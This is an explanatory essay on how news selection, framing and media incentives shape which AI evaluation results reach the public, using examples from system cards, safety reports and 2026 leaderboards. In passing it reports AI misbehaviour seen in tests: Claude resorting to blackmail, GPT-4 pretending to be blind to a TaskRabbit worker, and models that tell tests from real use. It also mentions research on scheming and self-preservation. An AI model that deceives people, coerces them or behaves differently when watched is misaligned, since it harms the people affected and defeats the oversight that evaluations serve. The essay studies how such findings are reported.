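# How news incentives shape which AI evaluation results reach the public

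## AI evaluations and how their results become news

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic evaluate their models before release, and universities, independent testing groups and government bodies also run evaluations. They have published thousands of results, mostly in research papers and system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's tests. Few people outside the field read these documents, so voters and lawmakers hear about tests mostly from the news, which covers only a small part of what testers publish.

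Journalists choose which AI evaluation results to report under deadlines, on tight budgets and in competition for readers. They also rely on shared habits of judgement, which media researchers have studied since the 1960s. What the tests can show and how newsrooms work both affect whether the coverage gives the public a wrong idea of AI risk.

### Three kinds of result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers use the scores to compare models, and leaderboards rank models by them. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. It often produces an example, such as a prompt that got past a safeguard. Safety evaluations test for serious harm. For instance, they may test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or would deceive the people in charge of it. These categories overlap because safety evaluations can use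 benchmarks and red-teaming as well as specially written scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than 120 pages. It includes benchmark scores for programming and hacking, red-teaming sessions with outside experts on biological weapons, and an assessment of deception, sabotage and self-preservation. A news story has room for one or two of these.

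Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evaluation gap."

### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) illustrates the difference with shutdown. A model might try to stop a researcher from switching it off without access to any command that would work, which is propensity without capability. Another model might prevent its own shutdown when a researcher tells it to, but never do so otherwise.

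*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the test setup (the prompts, tools, time and scoring) failed to bring out what it can do.

Propensities such as caution are harder to score than capabilities, because more is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. An overly cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so choosing the option with the highest average requires a moderate level of caution. Capabilities are easier to rank on a leaderboard, since a higher level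 always helps.

Testers have mostly measured capabilities, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, but this is changing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to examine propensities too, according to the research centre CSET. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers scoring guides and test questions for a wider range of propensities.

Serious misbehaviour may also be rare, and ordinary testing is bad at finding rare things. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, a benchmark of 520 requests has about a 5% chance of catching even one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how little a clean result is then worth. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either once in 1,000 requests or, if it is safer, once in 2,000. After *n* requests with no harmful answer, the odds of the worse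 possibility change by the factor

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]ⁿ

For 520 requests with no harmful answers, this ratio is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. A single harmful answer among the 520 gives 1.54, which is also modest but shifts the odds more. The same test gives much stronger evidence about common harms. If the two possible rates are one in 100 and one in 200, finding no harmful answers cuts the odds of the higher rate almost fourteenfold. Kaur defends using benchmarks to test for common harms.

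To study rare behaviour, testers write scenarios that provoke it. They might give a model a goal, block the honest routes and leave a dishonest one open, as in the test in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Kaur considers a procedure that draws out harm 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, a tester learns as much from one run that produces no harm as from roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts. But if the procedure draws out harm 90% of the time from both models, testers cannot use its results to distinguish them, even though the figure looks alarming in print.

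When a test provokes a failure that others can reproduce, it shows that a model can misbehave, but not how often it would. Summerfield and colleagues raise this objection to much of the research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. They argue that contrived scenarios reveal little about how common the behaviour would be in ordinary use. A news story that reports the failure but omits the scenario presents something the model can do as something it does in ordinary use.

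### From test to headline

The team that runs a test makes the first choices: the scenario, the number of runs and the rule for what counts as a failure. Each of these affects the result. Kaur points out that a tester can change a harm rate without changing the model. A rate reported without its test setup therefore loses much of its meaning.

The developer then decides what goes into the system card. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave its leadership an internal report with scores for every version it had tested during training, while the public card mostly gives results for the finished model. This is defensible because people use the finished model, but outsiders see less of how the versions differed. Cards can also contain errors. Anthropic published corrected figures for one of the tests in August 2025, well after the launch coverage.

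The next step is a press release, briefing or social media post. Communications staff usually control the first two, and researchers often write the posts themselves. Caveats are most likely to be lost at this step, and studies have tested it directly by comparing health research with its press releases. In AI, the caveat is sometimes included at first and lost later. Summerfield and colleagues describe a blog post by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which opened with a warning that the analysis was less rigorous than the group's published papers. Others cited the post widely anyway.

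A reporter has to notice an evaluation result before anyone can decide to cover it. Zamith's *News Values* describes two filters. Journalists never learn of most developments, and they turn only a small portion of the rest into stories. Developers with a publicity department have a clear advantage at the first filter. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, cites a 2018 study of UK coverage in which nearly 60% of articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general, so it is only a rough guide to how reporters find evaluation results now. At this step, readers can lose an independent opinion or the comparison that would show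 whether a figure is unusual.

Editors decide whether to run the story and how prominently, and they usually choose the headline. A headline has room for a finding but rarely for the test conditions behind it. After publication, other outlets, bloggers and ordinary users decide what to pass on, and many of them rely on the story or the headline alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the later steps, although it reviews many tests rather than reporting a single result. Its summary says it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which "could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected". The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, kept the finding qualified, saying that "some models" could tell the difference and alter their behaviour. By March the blog Intelligibberish had covered the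 finding under the headline *AI Systems Now Hide Dangerous Capabilities During Testing* (2026). The headline changed "some models" to "AI systems" and presented capabilities that tests might miss as ones the systems were hiding. The post also described the finding as "buried" in the report, although it was in both the summary and the press release.

People who retell an evaluation result can also leave out how the test was run, as an older case shows. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described the model trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that screens out bots), and pretending to be blind. The New York Times later used the episode in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. Summerfield and colleagues note that people who retell the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and that the model could not browse the web,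 so the researcher browsed for it. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the researcher prompted the lie.

### News values and the pressures behind them

News values are the qualities that make editors more likely to run a story. The classic list comes from two Norwegian peace researchers, Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*. They compared the world to a mass of radio stations all broadcasting at once and asked which signals a listener would notice. Their answer was twelve factors. An event is more likely to become news if it

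- unfolds within the time between two editions,
- is large,
- has one clear meaning,
- is culturally close or relevant to the audience,
- fits what people expect or want,
- is nevertheless surprising or rare,
- continues a story already in the news,
- balances the mix of other stories that day,
- concerns elite nations,
- concerns elite people,
- has individuals at its centre, or
- is negative.

An event need not have all of these factors, since strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Bad news does well partly because it scores on several at once. It tends to happen fast, people agree that it is bad, and it is less predictable than gradual progress. Galtung and Ruge also proposed that everyone along the chain, from correspondent to reader, selects by much the same factors and plays up whatever made the item newsworthy. A longer chain would then exaggerate more, which fits the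 blog headline above.

The two researchers based the list on reasoning about perception and had not watched journalists at work. They tested parts of it on 1,262 cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, tested the list on three British dailies and proposed ten different values. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, revised those ten after reading 711 lead stories from ten British papers in November 2014. They found bad news in 442 stories, surprise in 345 and good news in 137. Their current list has fifteen values, now including separate entries for conflict, exclusivity, drama, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability" (the likelihood that people will pass a story on).

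These counts cover only stories that newspapers printed. Harcup and O'Neill did not see the stories that editors turned down, so the counts cannot show that a bad result is more likely to be printed than a good one. They also concede that their method cannot fully separate why a newspaper chose a story from how it wrote the story up. Neither pair of researchers studied AI, but it is easy to see how the lists would apply. A new leaderboard record is quick and clear, and it involves powerful companies. A finding that a model deceived its testers is negative and surprising, and it involves conflict. A safety evaluation that finds nothing wrong meets few of the criteria on any of the lists.

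Harcup and O'Neill also review the practical pressures behind these news values. Stories that are expensive to report are less likely to appear, and a well-prepared press release is more likely to, because a short-staffed newsroom can turn it into copy quickly. Readers' clicks influenced story selection at the five largest Dutch newspapers, and a study of more than 300 US editors had similar results. Outlets that sell subscriptions also need to hold an audience. Deadlines and access also matter. A reporter who receives a long system card on launch day is likely to rely on the developer's summary, and the developer controls early access to the model and to the people who tested it.

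### Selection, framing and distortion

News selection is the process that determines which results reach the public. A frame is a story's angle, which makes some facts prominent and leaves others out. A horse-race frame, familiar from election reporting, focuses on who is ahead and who is gaining. A conflict frame focuses on a clash between sides, such as humans against machines.

The same results can support opposing headlines. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of requests that clearly broke its rules, against 98.96% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. One editor could write "New Claude handles 98% of harmful requests safely". Another could write "New Claude gives harmful answers 50% more often than earlier model", since the failure rate rose from 1.04% to 1.57%. Both headlines are accurate, but neither mentions that the extra safeguards Anthropic applied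 at release raised Opus 4's harmless response rate to 98.76%, within the margin of error of the older model. Real headlines on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* varied in the same way. Computer Weekly ran the neutral *Second ever international AI safety report published*, while CADE ran *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

From here on, "distortion" means the gap between what a reader comes to believe from coverage and what all the published results would support. (Galtung and Ruge use the word more narrowly, for playing up the newsworthy part of a story.) Coverage can be distorted even when every story is accurate. Imagine 100 published safety evaluations of similar quality, five of which found a serious failure. If newspapers accurately report four of the failures and one clean result, a reader who relies on them will think most evaluations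 find serious failures. Galtung (2020) later made the same complaint about foreign news, arguing that poor countries appear mainly when disaster strikes, and that this creates a systemic bias and leaves the world unprepared for their rise.

Counting stories is not enough to establish distortion, however. On Kaur's figures, a test that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare, but one reproduced failure can be strong evidence of a problem. An editor who reports the failure and leaves out the tests that found none may therefore be giving readers the better evidence. If reporters follow company announcements as closely as Nielsen suggests, readers may instead hear too much about record scores and too little about weaknesses. Galtung and Ruge had no independent record of events to compare with their press cuttings. Researchers on AI coverage are somewhat better placed,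 because they can compare the news with system cards and papers, though not with results that developers never publish.

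## Models of how news selection changes what readers believe

How much selective coverage misleads readers depends on how unevenly it reports different results and whether readers adjust for that. Simple models can separate these two effects. They also suggest why outlets choose the results they do and when selection is useful.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers publish 100 safety results in a year, 10 alarming and 90 reassuring. The press covers 60% of the alarming results and 5% of the reassuring ones. That makes 6 alarming stories and, on average, 4.5 reassuring ones. About 57% of the stories are alarming, although only 10% of the results are.

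A reader who knows the two coverage rates can work backwards. An alarming result is 12 times as likely to get a story (60% divided by 5%), so

odds in the news = true odds × 12

The odds in the news are 6 to 4.5, or 1.33 to 1. Dividing by 12, the ratio of the two coverage rates, gives odds of 1 to 9, which is the true share of 10%. A reader who does not make this correction believes the share is 57%. Reading more news does not help, because another year of coverage at the same rates would show the same 57%.

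López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave 186 students a very similar problem. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The student then guessed, for money, how many balls in the urn were red. Students who knew this rule chose 60 in 31% of their guesses, close to the correct share of one third. The figure was 53% for those who knew only that they were missing some draws and 57% for those who had no warning. All three groups grew more confident as the rounds went on.

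Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, explained the selection rule to every participant, but many still averaged only the numbers on their screens. Reminding participants about the missing numbers cut this neglect by about half. A reminder therefore seems to help people who know how the selection works, while a vague warning does little for people who don't. Most readers of AI news don't know how it is selected, because newspapers do not publish their coverage rates. But these readers have background knowledge that students in urn experiments lack, so the laboratory figures are a poor guide to the size of their error.

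### Adding a second filter

Developers also choose which results to publish. If they publish only half of their alarming results, testers still find 10 alarming results in 100, but journalists can see only five. Journalists then cover three of those and the same 4.5 reassuring ones, so the alarming share of stories falls from 57% to 40%.

Withholding has moved the coverage closer to the true 10%, because the two biases partly cancel. If developers published one alarming result in 12, the biases would cancel exactly, and the naive reader's estimate would be correct by coincidence. If they published one in 20, only about 6% of stories would be alarming, and the coverage would understate how common alarming results are.

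The careful reader now divides by 12 and gets odds of 1 to 18, or about 5%, which matches the published results (5 of 95) but is only half the true rate. If distortion means a gap from the published record, this reader's belief has none, yet it is still too optimistic. Judging whether the public is too worried or not worried enough therefore requires estimates of how both publication and news coverage filter the results, which alarming headlines alone can't provide.

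### Why outlets select as they do

In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) review the economic theory of media bias. They distinguish filtering, in which an outlet has room for only some of the facts, from false reports and needless omissions. One of their examples is a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Of three outlets, only Fox News mentioned that US forces had captured eight Iraqis, only The New York Times reported the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera described the civilian bodies at the hospital. When news outlets choose which AI test results to report, they are mostly filtering.

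Supply-side accounts focus on the people who produce the news. An owner may give up some profit to promote a view. *Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) focuses instead on journalists, whose career interests make some stories more likely than others. Owners may tolerate this because journalists will accept lower pay in exchange for more freedom in how they report. Sources, including AI developers, can also influence coverage.

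These accounts do not all predict the same AI coverage. If developers have the most influence, coverage should favour record scores and launch-day claims, and different outlets should run similar stories. If reporters' careers matter more, it should favour exposés, such as reports that an AI model deceived its testers. In the basic model, competition removes supply-side bias because readers leave the more slanted of two outlets, but this assumes that each outlet gathers its own evidence. When every reporter works from the same system card, a second outlet is a much weaker check on bias.

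Demand-side accounts start with readers, some of whom may enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) shows that when such readers share the same beliefs, competition lowers prices but does not reduce slant. When their beliefs differ, outlets divide the market and move to the extremes. If most people already fear AI, the model predicts that nearly all outlets will select alarming results. If opinion is split, it predicts that enthusiasts will read about record results and worried readers about failures. Someone who followed both kinds of outlet could still get a balanced picture.

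Readers who want only good information can also create a demand for slant. Someone who thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm will sensibly prefer an outlet that raises the alarm on weaker evidence. Readers also tend to judge an outlet more reliable when it reports what they already expect. Gentzkow and colleagues work out what this does to an ordinary outlet that wants to pass for an excellent one. If readers hold their view with probability *p*, and the outlet's evidence is right with probability *π*, the outlet misreports contrary evidence with probability

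*b* = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *π*) / [*p*(1 − *π*) + *π*(1 − *p*)]

When readers are 80% sure that an AI model is dangerous, *b* is 43% if the evidence is right 75% of the time and 23% if it is right 90% of the time. The incentive to slant also shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth soon, and Gentzkow and colleagues suggest this is why sports and weather reports show less bias. Readers can easily check a leaderboard position the same day, but a claim that an AI model would deceive its operators may stay unsettled for years, so the theory predicts more slant in safety stories than in stories about scores.

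The available evidence favours demand, though it comes from politics. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Media Bias* (2015), readers' ideology explained much of the variation in slant among US daily newspapers, and the owner's identity made no difference once researchers had allowed for the audience. Audience and event can both matter. Mastrorocco, Ornaghi and colleagues, in *Man Bites Dog*, found that local television stations gave more time to weather as it became more severe, and that stations in Democratic-leaning areas gave more time to extreme weather than those in Republican-leaning ones. A similar study of AI could compare how outlets with different audiences covered one system card. Differences that followed the audience would point to demand, and near-identical stories that followed the press release would point to supply. (Experiments on headlines measure what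 audiences click on more directly.)

### Can coverage make developers safer?

Selection also matters if developers change their behaviour to avoid bad press. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) modelled this with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy others who are doing better. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow either a careful outlet, which investigates and is usually right but whose readers pay for the work, or a careless one, which is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

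The table gives the average payoffs for one set of values from the paper. The developer earns 0.4 from adoption and pays 0.1 for safety. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05.

| What the user does | Safe product: user | Safe product: developer | Unsafe product: user | Unsafe product: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
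| Adopts nothing | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| Follows the careless outlet | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Follows the careful outlet | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.04 |

If users adopt everything, an unsafe developer earns more (0.40 against 0.30). If they follow the careful outlet, a safe one does (0.26 against 0.04). It follows from the payoffs that safety is worth its cost when

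(share of users following the careful outlet) × (2*q* − 1) × (value of adoption) > cost of safety

where *q* is the outlet's accuracy. With the values above, about 31% of users must follow the careful outlet. If its accuracy drops to 70%, the figure is 63%. Below 62.5% accuracy, coverage cannot make safety pay even if everyone follows it.

The same payoffs explain why good behaviour tends not to last. Once more than about 88% of developers are safe, careful reporting is no longer worth its cost, and users do better by adopting everything. Unsafe developers then profit from those users until careful reporting becomes worthwhile again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that this cycle repeats. When fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, users do best by refusing every product, which leaves developers no reason to invest in safety. With a slightly higher cost of careful reporting,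 38.6% of nearly 1.2 million starting points ended in this collapse, although simulations with smaller populations and occasional random changes of strategy could escape it. Coverage also failed when the cost of safety rose above roughly 0.25 or the cost of careful reporting above roughly 0.35.

The paper opens with real cases in which bad press seems to have led companies to change. Google improved its AI search answers after one of them recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, and OpenAI dropped contract terms that stopped departing staff from criticising it after Vox reported on them. Neither story began with a planned evaluation, and both were chosen as illustrations, so they provide little evidence of how often such pressure succeeds.

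The model's weakest assumption, as a description of AI news, is that a single figure captures accuracy. This makes the careful outlet as likely to condemn a safe product as to clear an unsafe one. News selection produces lopsided errors, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues name bias as a future addition. If the model is extended so that the two error rates can differ, the term (2*q* − 1) becomes the share of unsafe products the outlet flags minus the share of safe products it flags. An alarmist outlet might flag 95% of unsafe products and 60% of safe ones, while a promotional outlet flags 40% and 5%. The difference is 35 percentage points for both, so they give developers the same weak incentive. An outlet that condemned every product would give no incentive, even though it caught every unsafe one. Accuracy is also limited by the tests, because a reporter can rarely know more about an AI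 model's safety than the tests show.

The treatment of cost is generous too. Users pay for careful reporting, and careful outlets never go out of business. Real investigations are expensive, and rivals can repeat the findings for free. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, look at outlets that serve their own interests. In their model an outlet gains from investigating developers only if

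(share of users who follow its advice) × (chance that a guess would be wrong) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

If a guess is wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5 units, the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong must add up to more than 10 for investigating to be better than guessing, even when every user follows the advice. When both were low, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. This is discouraging for coverage of safety tests, because the public seldom learns which stories were right.

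Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also count only harm to the person using the product. A user who cares only about personal benefit has no reason to give up a useful model because it might help someone else build a weapon, however well the press covers the test that revealed the risk. The model therefore supports only the claim that accurate and affordable reporting can discipline developers whose products hurt their own customers.

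### The case for unequal coverage

Giving every result the same attention would be a poor use of readers' time. Nimark and Pitschner (2019), in *News media and delegated information choice*, start from the premise that nobody can monitor everything relevant to their decisions, so people delegate the selection to news outlets. Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, argues that mass news should work like a burglar alarm, drawing attention to acute problems instead of patrolling areas where nothing is wrong. By that standard, an editor can ignore 90 routine passes and lead with one serious failure. Bennett, in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, objected that the standard comes close to describing the news as it already is. Zaller also says his standard does not address accuracy, sensationalism or negativity, which are the main worries about AI coverage.

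*What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) models an outlet that wants only to help its audience. The outlet reports a fact when knowing it would improve people's decisions enough to justify the space it takes, so it favours surprises. The researchers tested a measure of surprise on US network television news from 1968 to 2013. Broadcasts were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen, which looks like a preference for bad news. Controlling for surprise reduced the gap to 2.4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Large rises were more common than large falls, so part of the apparent bias was a reasonable response to larger changes.

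For a result with two possible outcomes, the measure is the squared gap between what people expected and what happened. If readers correctly expect 10% of AI safety results to be alarming, an alarming result scores 0.9², or 0.81, and a reassuring one scores 0.1², or 0.01. By that measure, the 12-to-1 coverage ratio in the worked example could be quite reasonable, although the theory does not fix an exact ratio.

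This defence depends on what readers already believe. If years of selective coverage have convinced them that 57% of results are alarming, another alarming result scores only about 0.18 and a reassuring one 0.33. The reassuring result is now the bigger surprise, so an outlet that wanted to help its readers would give it more space. Armona and colleagues leave out this effect of coverage on expectations. An editor can easily limit it by stating in the story how many comparable tests found no problem.

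## Election studies of horse-race coverage, applied to AI leaderboards

A new leaderboard record is easy to write up as a story about who is winning. Political reporters have covered elections this way for decades, and researchers have studied who reads these horse-race stories, how they affect readers and when outlets run them. The findings apply to AI only where a leaderboard works like an opinion poll.

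### Who reads horse-race stories, and what they learn

In the weeks before the 2000 US presidential election, Iyengar, Norpoth and Hahn (2004) gave voters a CD-ROM with a wide choice of campaign reports and recorded what they read and for how long. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage, voters preferred reports on the horse race and on strategy, meaning how the candidates were trying to win. Strategy reports were especially popular with politically engaged voters, who are also the heaviest readers of campaign news. One explanation is that these people already know whom they support, so they have little use for more information on the issues but want to know whether their candidate will win.

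Recording what people read is better than asking what they like to read, since they may claim to prefer serious news. But the people who explored a disc of campaign reports were probably more interested in politics than most. If readers of AI news are similar, those who follow the subject most closely will click most on rankings, and outlets that watch their traffic will publish more rankings. The Monkey Cage adds that readers' tastes may not be the only cause, because journalists also enjoy writing about strategy, which lets them add their own interpretation instead of reporting the same speech again.

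*The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (Zoizner, 2021) combined 54 findings from 32 published and unpublished studies with 38,658 respondents. Strategic coverage, which includes horse-race coverage, increased political cynicism (*d* = 0.32), reduced knowledge of political substance (*d* = −0.31), and lowered readers' opinions of the news items themselves (*d* = −0.22). Zoizner found no evidence that it reduced political participation.

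The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals typically vary within a group. A *d* of 0.32 is fairly small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw strategic coverage will be more cynical about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The person who did not see it will be more knowledgeable, also about 59% of the time. Together with the CD-ROM study, the result on news items suggests that people choose horse-race stories and then rate them poorly.

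### Close contests and misread forecasts

Banducci and Hanretty (2014), in *Comparative determinants of horse-race coverage*, studied 160 print and broadcast outlets in 27 European countries at three points in time. After accounting for how educated and politically interested each outlet's audience was, they found that horse-race coverage was most frequent in polarised party systems with close contests, and in large markets with professional journalists. This finding does not fit easily with the traditional view that such coverage is low-quality news.

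Close races also give reporters more to tell. If surprise is measured as in the previous section, by the squared gap between what people expected and what happened, the average surprise from a two-way contest is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the favourite's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even race and about 0.05 for a race with a 95% favourite. By the same reasoning, news of who leads in AI is most informative when several developers are close together, but that is also when chance is most likely to decide their order.

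Readers can misjudge a close race even when the numbers are right. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) compared election forecasts that gave a candidate's expected vote share with forecasts that gave the candidate's probability of winning. People who saw the probability were more certain about who would win, and some confused it with the vote share. A candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of two points, has about an 84% probability of winning. Anyone who reads 84% as a vote share will expect a landslide. In a game where voting cost money, participants also voted less when the odds were lopsided. Zoizner's finding on participation was in the opposite direction, but it concerns strategic coverage in general.

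A leaderboard can mislead in a similar way, because ranks don't show whether first place leads second by half a point or 30 points.

### When a lead is larger than chance

Suppose one model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 78%. If the questions are a sample of all those the testers might have asked, each score has a margin of error, as a poll does. With a separate sample for each model, the standard error of the difference is

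√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The two-point lead is therefore about 0.8 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 44% of the time. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they rule out chance, which would take nearly 3,200 questions per model for a two-point lead.

The same two-point lead, within the margin of error, can sound stronger when reported as a probability. If neither model was the favourite beforehand, the first now has about a 78% chance of being the better one (the match with the second model's score is a coincidence).

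In practice, both models usually answer the same questions, which changes the sum. Questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If the first model alone is right on *b* questions and the second alone on *c*, the lead in standard errors is roughly

(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A two-point lead on 500 questions means that *b* is 10 more than *c*, but the total number of disagreements can vary widely.

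| Only the first model is right | Only the second model is right | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 78 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 |

The top row shows what to expect if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and the result is the same as before. In the bottom row, the models fail on nearly the same questions, and the lead is probably real. A reporter who has only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart, but could if the tester published the number of disagreements.

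A model can lead a crowded leaderboard by luck. If five models would each get 80% in the long run and each took a separate 500-question test, the top one would score about 82% on average and the bottom one about 78%. A headline could then name a winner even though all five models are equally accurate.

Some stories do print the margin of error. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covered AA-3D, a leaderboard that rates models on building interactive 3D scenes. Its Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. The story reported 95% confidence intervals of 1,246 to 1,297 for Anthropic's Fable and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 1,204. These intervals do not overlap, so Fable's lead over Sonnet is very unlikely to be luck. Sonnet's two-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is far smaller than the margin of error, so it is almost no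 evidence that Sonnet is better.

The AA-3D figures date from November 10. A week later, Artificial Analysis, which runs the leaderboard, announced new scores in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now led with 1,318, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 1,259, 12 points behind Fable. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 12-point gap means graders would prefer Fable's scene to Sol's about 52% of the time.

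### ARC-AGI-3: two setups, two leaders

Margins of error cover only the chance variation from which questions a test includes. The test setup can affect scores far more, as it did in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. A model must explore each game and work out the goal, and it is scored on how efficiently it plays as well as whether it finishes.

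ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features that the developer built for its own model. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

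GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), which put it 8.7 points ahead of Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably from the adapted setup because it is so far above 79%. If so, Astra led by 2.3 points there, and each company could accurately say that its model was ahead.

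The dispute over which setup is fairer began that summer, after Claude Opus 5 took the lead on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2%, against 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI replied in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning, which the standard setup discarded after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize answered that a common setup without developers' own settings made the comparison fair. Part of the argument was whether ARC Prize had reached Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had, which would have made the common setup not quite neutral.

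ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapted one is closer to what customers can get, since any developer can use the features involved. The choice of setup made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum reasoning effort and 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none". The best adapted run scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

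### How outlets reported the scores

The Brazilian site TecStudio covered the November result in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out flaws"). The article opens with the 100% and says that ARC Prize confirmed it. It mentions neither the adapted setup nor the 70.3%, so a reader would conclude that Astra had beaten every rival on the benchmark. The article also reports complaints from users, Astra's seventh place on another index, and Fable's lead on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis. It repeats a claim from its source, the technology site Wccftech, that Astra was about eight times cheaper per task than Fable, although the costs it gives, $4 for Astra and $26.50 for Fable, differ by a factor of 6.6.

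The same omission had already led to a misleading comparison in September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The trade site Techzine compared that score with Sol's 7.8% in *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI’s answer to Fable, begins rolling out* (2026), although only the 7.8% came from the standard setup. The technology outlet TNW made the same comparison and, three days after the launch, explained the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than the 92 implied by the mixed comparison. TNW noted that the smaller gain was still enormous.

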